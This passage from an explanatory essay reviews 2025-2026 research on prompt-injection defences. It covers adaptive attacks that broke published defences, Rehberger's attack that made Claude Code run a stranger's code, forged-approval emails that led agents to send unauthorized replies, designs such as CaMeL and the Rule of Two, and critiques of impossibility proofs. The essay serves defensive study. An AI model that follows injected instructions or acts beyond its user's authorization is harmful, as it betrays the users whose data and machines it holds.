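| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | above 90% each |
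| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a secret test task | every case tested |
| MELON | Repeats the run without the user's request and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |
| RPO (jailbreaks) | Adds an optimized protective instruction | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |

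Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. The difference comes mainly from how they tested. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks while reading text that contains planted injections. Its own static attacks succeeded against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching as little as 1% of the time. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2% success rate on the same benchmark.

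Attacks on MELON give some idea of how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. MELON relies on keeping secret the dummy request it uses for the repeated run. An attacker who knew nothing about MELON still succeeded 76% of the time, because some of the texts the search produced happened to get past it. Full knowledge raised the success rate from 76% to 95%, so most of the weakness did not depend on the attacker knowing the defence.

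On a subset of the scenarios, human contestants succeeded in all of them despite limited feedback, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of people worked on the problem and a scenario counted as broken if any of them succeeded. But real attackers also work in large numbers and need only one success. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing a language-model defence is closer to ordinary computer security, where experts write each attack by hand, than to the study of adversarial images.

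These rates are for an attacker with plenty of computing power, and the team did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. Some of the attacks also used feedback, such as a detector's confidence score, that a stranger sending an email would not get. The team followed each designer's own test procedure, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences. A detector that a determined expert evades 90% of the time may still stop most amateurs. Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors as a useful but limited part of a larger defence.

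Nor do the results rule out a better defence later. Nasr and colleagues hope that stricter testing will help somebody build a reliable one.

### A lesson that did not carry over

Nasr and colleagues also write that the lessons from earlier work on image classifiers "seem to have been overlooked" and that the testing of language-model defences is "strictly *worse*" than the testing of image defences was a decade earlier. They say designers mostly reuse a fixed list of old attacks, or run a general-purpose automated attack without adapting it to the defence.

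The charge is damaging because adaptive attacks had become standard in papers on image defences by 2020. Language-model researchers knew that literature, and some had contributed to it, but they did not carry the practice over to the new problem. The attack papers of 2017 to 2020 seem to have changed what reviewers expected of papers about images much more than what they expected of papers about security in general.

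Forgetfulness is probably only part of the explanation. An adaptive attack on an image classifier takes little computation, while one well-known automated attack on language models needs careful tuning and makes 256,000 queries to produce a string of 20 tokens, the word fragments that models read. In 2024, a designer who wanted to test a defence properly had no equivalent of AutoAttack to download. For academic researchers, Nasr and colleagues suggest the easier steps of spending some time attacking their own defence by hand and releasing it in a form that others can easily attack.

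### What newer models let through

Companies now publish success rates for prompt injection in their system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. The rates vary so much with the setting that a single figure is not very informative. VentureBeat reported the rates for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, even without safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

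If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker's success rate would pass 78.6% after eight attempts. It took 200, so the scenarios must differ greatly. In some, the attack succeeds almost at once, while in about a fifth it had still not succeeded after 200 attempts. The single-attempt average, which is the figure most likely to appear in a headline, hides this variation.

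A single system card can also support opposite conclusions. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model had the best result yet seen on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, used the same card to report that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. It also criticized the card for disclosing such regressions quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Both statements can be true, because a model can improve on one benchmark and get worse on another.

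### Zero out of 720

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user to approve each risky action. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, while separate probes scan incoming text for injected instructions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers wrote 72 scenarios, which Anthropic did not see, and ran each ten times. An attack counted as successful if it caused irreversible harm, such as leaked data or financial fraud.

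| Agent | Attack success rate with automatic review | Attack success rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The second column shows that the Claude models already resisted more than 99.9% of these attacks without auto mode, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. The test therefore provides good evidence of the models' resistance to this set of attacks, but the zero is very little evidence that auto mode works. OpenAI's review layer had more attacks to stop, and it cut the successes from about 137 to 42.

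A result of zero is also consistent with a small failure rate. If the 720 attempts were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker who reached 10,000 agents would hijack about 40 of them. But each scenario was repeated ten times, so the attempts were not independent. If we count the 72 scenarios instead, the data are consistent with up to 4% of such scenarios being vulnerable.

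Anthropic discloses a more important limitation that neither calculation accounts for. The testers had optimized their attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the test. For the newer models, these were static attacks, like those that had made spotlighting look 99% secure. Nicholas Carlini, who had warned people about this for nine years and co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*, is a named contributor to the article.

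Willison (2026) raised doubts on 8 August, the day after Anthropic's article appeared. He agreed that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every step, and wrote that he would love the claim about prompt injection to be true. But he wanted more independent confirmation, and he described a kind of attack that he couldn't see any version of auto mode stopping.

On 26 August Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who blogs as wunderwuzzi, published such a test in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026). He built an attack specifically for Opus 5 in auto mode. The user asked only for a summary of a web page, but in 60 to 80% of runs the agent ran the attacker's code on the user's machine. Crosley gives the counts behind those percentages in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. The main attack worked in three of five runs, and two versions of a variant worked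 in three and four of five.

Three successes in five runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%, but they do show that the rate for an attacker who studies the product is not close to zero. This doesn't contradict Rehberger's result, because Rehberger used attacks prepared for an older model, while the commissioned test used an attack prepared for this one.

According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed. Anthropic had written that auto mode "does not eliminate risk", and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. But few people who see 0.00% on a chart will guess that a product working as designed can run a stranger's code. Rehberger advises running the agent in an isolated environment and monitoring it, whatever mode it is in.

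Results like these also become outdated quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, so neither the zero nor Rehberger's rates describe the company's newest models.

### An email task in CaMeL

Rehberger's advice is based on the assumption that someone will fool the model. Several groups designed systems around that assumption in 2025. The most ambitious attempt is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced that March in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

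Suppose a user tells an assistant to send Bob the document he asked for at the last meeting. The meeting notes, which several people can edit, contain Bob's address and the name of the document. Unlike CaMeL, an ordinary agent reads the notes and then decides what to do next, so anyone who can edit the notes can influence the decision.

1. A planning model sees the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program that opens the notes, extracts Bob's address and the document's name, fetches the document and emails it to that address.
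2. An interpreter runs the program line by line. The interpreter is ordinary software, so nobody can talk it into anything.
3. To extract the address and the name, the interpreter hands the notes to a separate reading model that has no tools. This model can only return values of the requested type.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may see it. The address gets a label saying that it came from the notes, and the document gets the list of people who have access to it.
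5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a policy. The email may go to an address that the user typed. An address from anywhere else is acceptable only if its owner already has access to the document. Otherwise the email doesn't go out unless the user approves it.

Suppose an attacker has edited the notes. If they added an instruction to delete the user's inbox, nothing happens, because the program has no step that deletes anything and the reading model can't add one. If they replaced Bob's address with their own, the reading model returns the false address and the program continues to the last line, where the policy stops it because the attacker isn't on the document's list of readers.

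The interpreter prevents untrusted text from changing which steps the program takes, and it prevents data from flowing to places the policies forbid. This guarantee holds however susceptible the reading model is to injection, so an adaptive attacker can optimize against that model indefinitely without making the program take a new action.

The guarantee has limits, several of which Debenedetti and colleagues point out. An attacker who edits the notes could still make the assistant send Bob the wrong document, as long as Bob already has access to it. If the user asks for a summary of an email, text in the email can make the summary false. Information can also leak indirectly, for example if the number of times a program loads a public page depends on something private. Someone also has to write the policies, which can let data out if they are too loose or, if too strict, interrupt users so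 often that they approve everything.

CaMeL completes 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent with no defence. The first version of the paper reported 67%. CaMeL also uses nearly three times as many tokens on a typical task, which makes it slower and more expensive. The hardest tasks for it are those whose next step depends on what a document says, because the planner has to write the program without reading the document.

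"Every defence fails" is false if CaMeL counts as a defence, since it has a security guarantee and still completes most of its tasks. But CaMeL doesn't refute the narrower claim that no one can stop a model from being fooled by the text it reads. It does nothing to prevent this, and its whole design would be unnecessary if someone could.

### Six patterns and a rule of thumb

Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues generalized the approach in June 2025 in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences. They describe six ways to achieve this, each of which makes the agent somewhat less flexible.

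| Pattern | What the system does | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions without seeing the results | React to what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | Fixes the list of actions before the model reads anything untrusted | Change the plan halfway through |
| Map-reduce | Gives each document to a separate, isolated model that returns a restricted answer | Combine details freely across documents |
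| Dual model | Lets one model plan while another, without tools, reads | Plan on the basis of what the text says |
| Code, then execute | Has the model write a program first, as in CaMeL | Add steps that nobody foresaw |
| Context minimization | Deletes text, such as the user's prompt, once it is no longer needed | Refer back to the deleted text |

The patterns differ in how much they prevent. If an agent fixes its plan in advance to read the calendar and then email a summary to the boss, an attacker who controls a calendar entry can't add other actions but can still influence what the summary says. The action selector prevents this by never showing the model the results of its actions, so it suits a customer-service menu but not research.

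Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, from 31 October 2025, is simpler and needs no new software. It allows an agent at most two of three properties within one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent must be supervised, either through a person's approval or some other reliable check.

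An email assistant that reads messages from strangers, searches a private inbox and sends replies has all three properties. Its designer could let it draft replies without sending them, or restrict it to messages from known senders. Willison liked the rule but objected that an agent with only two of the properties can still do harm, for example if it reads untrusted text and can change things but has no access to private data.

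Human supervision is the weak point. In a study that Anthropic commissioned to justify auto mode, a vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and replaced one approval prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been careless because they were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, but Claude Code's real users also approve 97% of the prompts they see. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

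Claude Code often has all three of Meta's properties, because it can read web pages, see private code and run commands. Under the Rule of Two, its safety depends on whether the classifier is a reliable enough check to stand in for a person. The study suggests that the classifier is much better than a tired person at catching dangerous commands, but Rehberger's attack suggests that it is not yet good enough.

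### Why the designers changed course

The publication dates make it unlikely that the attack studies led engineers to these designs. *The Attacker Moves Second* appeared seven months after CaMeL and four months after the design patterns. Zhan and colleagues published only weeks before CaMeL, too late to have inspired such a complicated system.

CaMeL's central idea is even older. It builds on the dual-model pattern that Willison published in April 2023, in which one model plans and another reads. He had no large study of broken defences to go on, but he believed that filters would fail and designed the pattern to work even if they did.

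The papers give similar reasons. Debenedetti and colleagues object that training or prompting a model to behave securely provides no guarantee. Their alternative draws on decades of work on conventional software, where engineers control what a program may do and where its data may go. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues likewise describe defences inside the model as heuristics. They write "we believe it is unlikely" that general-purpose agents can yet offer reliable safety, which openly presents the claim as a folk belief. Meta says its rule draws on one that the developers of the Chromium browser use for handling untrusted input, and on Willison's "lethal trifecta", a similar list of three dangerous properties. It presents the rule as provisional, to be followed until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection.

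Earlier work on image classifiers is probably also a source of evidence, though a less visible one. Five of CaMeL's ten authors, including Carlini and Tramèr, went on to co-write *The Attacker Moves Second*. Carlini and Tramèr had spent years breaking defences for image classifiers, so they had good reason to expect defences for language models to fail too, before they had measured it. If that experience shaped their view, the measurements that changed their course were the ones made on image classifiers from 2017 to 2020.

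*The Attacker Moves Second* may have influenced testing more than design. Its recommendations are about evaluation, and it doesn't advise against hardening models. OpenAI described its automated attacker two months later, and two of the paper's authors, including Milad Nasr, worked at OpenAI. But OpenAI says it was working on the problem long before it launched the browser, so the paper doesn't deserve much credit for that. Anthropic hired outside testers and hid their scenarios from its own developers, which is more rigorous than the testing of most of the twelve defences. But it then published a headline figure from attacks tuned to a different model.

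Anthropic commissioned a more demanding test for the same article. Apollo Research spent two weeks attacking auto mode's classifier with synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions, and shared the ones that worked. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Apollo had held back. The share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Many of these attacks weren't prompt injections, so the 7% can't be compared directly with the zero. But it comes from people who were trying to beat the classifier, and Anthropic warns that it doesn't represent the miss rate in ordinary use.

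In his August post Willison gave a newer reason to limit what agents can reach. He was struck by how good the latest models are at finding ways through firewalls when the instructions seem to come from a credible source. A more capable model may be harder to fool, but it is also more useful to an attacker who succeeds. He resolved to work harder at running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

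## The 2026 proofs that prompt injection cannot be prevented

Somebody could still build a better defence against prompt injection, no matter how many existing ones attackers break. Four works from 2026 try to rule this out with mathematics. Many practitioners already consider the question closed. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* calls prompt injection "an unsolvable problem", and *The Prompt Injection Impossibility* (2026), a post on Daniel Vaughan's blog, presents two of the four works as formal proofs that it "cannot be fully solved". All four contain correct mathematics, but none proves that a company can't protect its agents, and two draw conclusions that their proofs don't fully support.

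### A theorem about wrapper defences

A wrapper defence filters or rewrites a prompt before the model sees it. In April, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved that no wrapper can have all of these properties:

- Continuity: similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- Utility preservation: safe prompts pass through unchanged.
- Completeness: every prompt is safe after rewriting.

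The proofs assume that each prompt has a danger score, which measures how far the model's behaviour departs from what its developers want, and that similar prompts have similar scores. A prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold. The proofs also assume that some prompts score above the threshold and some below, and that the space of prompts is connected, which roughly means that it is all in one piece.

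1. Because the space has no gaps, the safe region must have an edge. Take a prompt *z* on that edge that is not safe itself but has safe prompts as close to it as you like.
2. The safe prompts near *z* score below the threshold and the score never jumps, so *z* can't score above the threshold. It can't score below it either, or it would be safe. It scores exactly the threshold.
3. The wrapper leaves the safe prompts near *z* unchanged.
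4. Similar prompts get similar rewrites, so the rewrite of *z* must be as close as you like to those safe prompts, which are as close as you like to *z*. The only possible rewrite of *z* is therefore *z* itself.
5. The model receives *z*, which is not safe, so the wrapper is not complete.

This failure can be small. Suppose every prompt is a number *x* from 0 to 1, its danger score is *x*, and the threshold is 0.5. One wrapper lowers every number above 0.5 to 0.5, so its output is min(*x*, 0.5). A stricter wrapper lowers every number above 0.49 to 0.49.

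| Prompt | Output with a cap of 0.5 | Output with a cap of 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.49 |

The wrapper with a cap of 0.5 is continuous and leaves every safe prompt unchanged. It fails only because its highest outputs score exactly 0.5, and the definition of safety requires a score below 0.5. Lowering the cap to 0.49 makes every output safe, but the wrapper then alters safe prompts that score between 0.49 and 0.5, changing their scores by at most 0.01. If prompts are evenly spread, this affects 2% of the safe ones.

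Bhatt and colleagues consider compromises of this kind and write that the impossibility result still holds. But they prove that if a wrapper may change the scores of safe prompts by up to ε, then some output scores at least the threshold minus ε. In the example, that bound is 0.49, which is safe by their own definition. They acknowledge elsewhere that the theorem is "true but harmless" if the model's behaviour at the threshold is benign, and they advise developers to put the threshold where the model politely refuses.

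### When unsafe prompts get through

A stronger theorem in the same paper shows that a wrapper leaves some prompts clearly above the threshold if the danger score rises faster in one direction than the wrapper can lower it.

Suppose prompts vary in two directions, and the score rises by 5 per unit in one and by 1 per unit in the other. The wrapper moves prompts only in the second direction. Let *K* be the most by which the wrapper can multiply the distance between two prompts, and suppose *K* is 2. The wrapper leaves the edge prompt *z* unchanged. Consider a prompt 0.1 away from *z* in the steep direction, which scores 0.5 above the threshold. Its rewrite must lie within 0.2 of *z*, so the wrapper can move it by at most 0.3. Moving it that far in the shallow direction lowers its score by only 0.3, so it stays at least 0.2 above the threshold.

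In general, unsafe prompts survive if *G* > ℓ(*K* + 1), where *G* is the steepest slope of the danger score at *z* and ℓ is the most the score changes per unit of distance when the wrapper moves a prompt. In the example, *G* = 5, ℓ = 1 and *K* = 2, so the condition holds. But ℓ depends on the wrapper. If the wrapper moved prompts straight down the steepest slope, ℓ would be at least 5 and the theorem would not apply. The condition therefore holds only for wrappers that move prompts in directions that lower the score inefficiently.

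The paper's experiment illustrates this. Bhatt and colleagues mapped GPT-3.5 Turbo's danger scores on a grid by how indirectly a prompt asks for unsafe content and how much it invokes authority. This took about 130 minutes and $15. They filled 82 cells, of which 66 were unsafe, and then simulated wrappers that move prompts around the grid. To meet the steepness condition, they used a wrapper that moves prompts almost sideways, at 89.5° to the direction in which danger falls fastest. The theorem predicted that three cells would stay unsafe, and all three did, along with 65 others. Nobody trying to protect a model would build that wrapper. Another, which could move a prompt up to eight cells towards safety, left no unsafe cells. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only to continuous wrappers, because the second wrapper jumps between cells.

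The choice of threshold can also decide whether the theorem applies. GPT-5 mini never scored above 0.5, so with a threshold of 0.5 it had no unsafe prompts and the theorem did not apply. In another run, with a threshold of 0.3, half of the 14 cells the team had filled were unsafe. These tests concern jailbreaks, not instructions hidden in a web page or an email.

### Gaps between real prompts

Real prompts are strings of tokens, and no prompt lies halfway between "summarize this email" and "forward this email". Requiring a wrapper to be continuous does not restrict what it can do with separate points like these. Bhatt and colleagues themselves give the simplest example, in which there are only two prompts, one safe and one unsafe. A wrapper that turns both into the safe one has all three properties.

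They answer this objection in two ways. The first is to extend the scores for finitely many prompts to a continuous score on a connected space, which is always possible. The trilemma then applies to the extended space, but the prompt that the wrapper fails on may be one of the points added between real prompts, which no attacker can type.

The paper's other answer is a separate theorem for finite sets. If a wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes everything safe, it must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one. This is true but not a serious limitation, because a wrapper that replaces every attack with "the user's message was removed" does it on purpose. The paper describes this as how such a defence works. But the rewritten prompt no longer shows whether the original was an attack, so a company that wants to investigate attacks has to record prompts before the wrapper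 changes them.

Bhatt and colleagues also list what their theorems do not cover:

- training the model to behave safely, or changing its architecture
- defences that make abrupt decisions, such as blocklists and classifiers
- filters on the model's output
- combinations of several defences, including systems that may reject a prompt
- thresholds that adapt
- review by a person

The list covers most of what companies use. None of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke in 2025 clearly meets the theorem's conditions. The detectors block text outright, so they can treat two nearly identical prompts completely differently. Extra training changes the model and leaves the prompt unchanged, and the methods that add markers or repeat instructions alter safe prompts as well. The trilemma therefore can't explain why those defences failed. It supports the narrower design choice of not relying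 on a single smooth rewriter and letting the system refuse some prompts.

### What the computer check settles

The team checked their theory in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. The files contain about 360 theorems and no unproved steps beyond three standard axioms. The conclusions therefore follow from the assumptions, but the check doesn't establish whether prompts form a connected space, whether "continuous" describes any product on the market, or whether a score of exactly 0.5 corresponds to any harm.

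The files contain an example of the difference. An earlier version of the theorem about surviving unsafe prompts used the danger score's greatest slope anywhere in place of ℓ. Its condition required the slope at one point to be more than *K* + 1 times the greatest slope anywhere, which is impossible. Lean accepted the proof because no prompt could meet the condition, so none could contradict the theorem. Bhatt and colleagues noticed that this version applied to no prompts on surfaces that slope equally in all directions, and replaced it.

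### How well representations reveal where text came from

Dewank Pant, Shruti Lohani and Avijit Kumar studied the model itself in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, from June. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a representation, and uses the same procedure for the developer's instructions and a stranger's email. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate for guessing from a representation which kind of text it came from is

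½(1 − TV).

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce the same representations equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same one. Suppose it is 0.98. Then, out of 100 trusted and 100 untrusted texts, 98 of each kind can be identified from their representations, and the other two of each kind cannot be told apart. The best possible guesser is right about the 196 identifiable texts and, on average, wrong about two of the other four. Its error rate is therefore 2 in 200, or 1%, which matches the formula.

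This 1% is an average over ordinary text, not an attack success rate, whereas an attacker can stick to ambiguous text. A model may also refuse an instruction whose source it can't identify, for example because the request looks harmful, or follow one that it correctly attributes to a stranger. A TV of 0.98 is therefore compatible with attack success rates of both 0% and 100%.

The result also depends on the representations overlapping. They certainly overlap in the model's input, because a word like "the" gets the same numbers wherever it appears. Pant and colleagues found that between 62% and 82% of the tokens in a collection of system prompts, depending on the model, also occurred in ordinary user messages. But the overlap is an assumption in later layers, where the model makes its decisions and the representation of "the" also reflects the text around it.

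To support the assumption that system prompts and user messages overlap inside a model, the paper compares 300 of each in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Their maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was 0.61 at the input, peaked at 0.91 in an early layer and fell to 0.76 in the last. The paper concludes that the distributions never fully separate, but this measure can't establish that, because it reflects how far apart two groups are as well as whether they overlap. Two wide clusters that lie side by side without touching can have a modest discrepancy even though their total variation distance (TV) is 1. The comparison also used ordinary user messages, and an attacker who imitates a system prompt would probably produce more overlap. The assumption may well be true, but nobody has shown it for the layers that matter.

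### "Cannot be guaranteed" and "will fail"

The paper's main theorem concerns a property called semantic-faithful control. A model has it if its important decisions, such as whether to refuse a request or call a tool, depend only on what untrusted text means, not on how it is encoded. For example, if such a model refuses a request in plain English, it must also refuse it in base64, a code that turns text into letters and digits. A request has infinitely many encodings and training covers only some of them, so good behaviour in training does not guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

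That much is correct. But the proof then concludes that the property fails on an unseen encoding because a defence "cannot guarantee" the right decision there, which doesn't follow. Testing a sorting program on a thousand lists doesn't guarantee that it will sort the next one, but the program may still sort every list correctly, and it may be possible to prove this from the code. Certified defences for image classifiers similarly guarantee the answer for infinitely many altered images, even though the classifier was trained on a finite collection. A model that refuses every request also has semantic-faithful control, since its decisions never change, so the property is possible, although such a model is useless. The abstract contains both claims, first that perfect prevention "cannot be guaranteed" and later that it "is impossible".

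In a small experiment in the paper, Pant and colleagues tried five known attack techniques on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and both models refused every time. The attacks changed only the length and wording of the refusals. Pant and colleagues present this as evidence that untrusted text reaches the computations behind a decision, and acknowledge that the decision itself stayed the same. The good evidence that real models lack the property comes from successful attacks. In 2023, for example, Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of apparently meaningless tokens that turn refusals into compliance on several models.

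*TRAP* (2026), a benchmark for leaks of private information, contains a similar proof. A language model normally gives every token in its vocabulary some probability above zero, so no instruction or training can make the probability of leaking a secret exactly zero. But that probability could be as small as one in a trillion trillion, which few companies would worry about. *TRAP* adds that the probability of a leak approaches certainty as the attack gets longer, which would be a serious problem if it happened at realistic lengths. The proof supports keeping secrets where the model can't access them, rather than relying on instructions or training to protect them.

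The inseparability paper supports a similar choice. It exempts systems designed to keep trusted and untrusted text separate, for example by processing them in different networks, restricting which text can influence which decisions, or leaving authorization to a program outside the model. It mentions ASIDE, a 2025 design by Egor Zverev and colleagues that gives instruction tokens and data tokens different representations from the first layer. Being exempt from the theorem doesn't make such a model secure, since it could still act on text that it correctly classifies as data.

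Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection to buffer overflows, in which an attacker's data overwrites a program's memory and runs as code. Engineers took about three decades to contain these attacks, using several defences that each stopped particular techniques. The comparison is a reason to expect gradual progress, and it fits the record of prompt injection better than "impossible" does.

### Real and forged approvals

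*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that some attacks would still work even if agents could perfectly separate instructions from data. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. That is a factual claim with no hidden instruction, so the agent needs to know whether it is true. An agent that ignores all such claims will reject legitimate requests.

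Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian analyse these cases with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. It holds that whether sharing information is appropriate depends on the norms of the situation, which cover who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared. A doctor may send test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory from sharing information to taking actions. In their account, a prompt injection makes a forbidden action look appropriate by giving the agent a false belief about one of these conditions, for example that someone has given consent.

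The theorem compares two situations that look identical to the agent. In one the approval is real, and in the other an attacker has forged it. The agent must therefore act with the same probability in both. If that probability is 30%, the agent acts on 30% of the forged approvals and wrongly blocks 70% of the real ones. The two error rates always add to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

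The proof is short and correct, but the two error rates are a poor guide to how often the agent will be wrong, because real and forged claims are rarely equally common. If 999 of every 1,000 such emails are genuine, an agent that always pays makes one mistake per thousand, and one that never pays makes 999. Which policy is better depends on how much harm a fraudulent payment does compared with a delayed refund. Human accountants face the same trade-off, and companies still manage to process expenses.

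The theorem also does not show that every deployment contains such pairs of situations, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state. If the agent can look up approvals in the company's own records, the real and forged claims no longer look alike. They reply that attackers can invent an open-ended range of contexts, while each verification method covers only some of them. Their reply is plausible for an agent that is allowed to take any action on its own. But a company can also limit its agent to actions that it can verify and send the rest to a person.

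In their experiments, which used no verification, an attacking model wrote emails to persuade an assistant to send a reply that its user had not authorized, and revised them after each failure. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with under 1% for unoptimized emails. Its most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the thread. An email program could check whether the user had sent that message, so this attack exploits a missing check rather than a question that is impossible to answer.

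In another test, a colleague's email combined a task the user had authorized with one the user had not. GPT-5.2 carried out the unauthorized task in 65% of scenarios. When the user had said explicitly that messages to outsiders needed approval, the rate fell to 12%, and two other models stopped carrying out the unauthorized task altogether. By contrast, Meta's SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injected instructions, sent unauthorized replies to 88% of emails that falsely claimed authorization, compared with 54% for ordinary Llama.

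When *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* first appeared in May, its abstract said that this view of the problem suggested an "impossibility result". The November version changed this to "impossibility argument", which is more accurate because the theorem applies only when two situations look the same, and the paper still argues only informally that an attacker can always create such a pair. The work supports spending money on verification, such as signed approvals and checks against company records, and requiring users to state the limits of what they delegate.

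### Gödel and guardrails

Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published *Robust AI Security and Alignment* in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. NIST announced the article in June as a mathematical proof. According to NIST's news release, the proof implies that for every AI system, some prompt will make it break its rules.

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent, machine-checkable set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev's December 2025 preprint uses Gregory Chaitin's later version of this result, which concerns the length of computer programs. Vassilev considers a policy that bans infinitely many prompts and a checker that verifies proofs about those prompts.

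1. Pick a large number, such as a million. Only finitely many programs are a million bits long or shorter, so they can't print all of the banned prompts. Some banned prompts need a longer program.
2. Suppose the checker could confirm a proof that one particular prompt needs a longer program. Someone could then write a search program that goes through all prompts and proofs, stops at the first confirmed case and prints that prompt.
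3. The search program has to contain the number one million, which takes 20 bits, and some fixed instructions. In total it is much shorter than a million bits.
4. A short program has now printed a prompt that supposedly needs a long one. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm such a proof.

The unprovable statement is therefore that "every algorithm that outputs x" is longer than a certain number of bits. It doesn't concern whether the prompt x is harmful or whether a filter can catch it. Suppose a policy bans every prompt that contains the word "bomb". There are infinitely many of these, and for a large enough number of bits, no checker can prove that any of them needs a program longer than that. Vassilev's theorem therefore holds for this policy, but a simple text search still catches every banned prompt. The preprint nevertheless concludes that there are "adversarial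 prompts that will evade any policy".

An attacker could ask about explosives without using the word, and the preprint describes many such tricks, including poetry, role play and pictures made of typed characters. This is a good reason to distrust filters, but it follows from the ambiguity of language and doesn't depend on Gödel's work.

Real models accept prompts of limited length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. The preprint has a second theorem for this case. Its proof allows for short programs that can print all of the banned prompts. If such programs exist, the statement that was supposed to be true but unprovable is false, and the preprint counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker can't prove the statement. But a checker should not prove false statements, so this failure is not a defect.

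The analogy with Gödel suggests a different conclusion if we take it seriously. A sound system of logic proves no falsehoods but leaves some truths unproved. The equivalent guardrail is a filter that lets a prompt through only if it can prove the prompt harmless. Such a filter admits no harmful prompts but blocks some harmless ones, so it reduces usefulness but not security. The abstract of the published article also no longer mentions Gödel, though he features prominently in the news release.

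NIST cites the proof in recommending that companies search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev describes the goal as making new exploits cost more than attackers can afford. The advice is sensible, but years of broken defences already supported it. The theorem adds little because it doesn't establish how much effort a successful attack takes.

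### How readers have used the proofs

Published criticism of the four works is hard to find, perhaps because they are so recent. The papers by Bhatt and colleagues and by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the clearest accounts of the works' limits, but readers have often left those limits out. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* repeats the strong reading of Vassilev's proof in its headline. Daniel Vaughan's blog mentions that the trilemma concerns continuous wrappers, but presents it and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's work as two formal proofs of the same impossibility, although the trilemma is about a type of filter and their work is about missing evidence.

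Technical readers can misread a computer-checked proof too. *Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs* (2026) builds on the trilemma and credits it with establishing "the inevitability of failure", which the trilemma does not prove. The paper also mixes up the constants in the steepness condition, describing *K* as a property of the model and *G* as a property of the defence. In the original, *K* belongs to the defence and *G* is the slope of the danger score.

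### Proofs that some defences work

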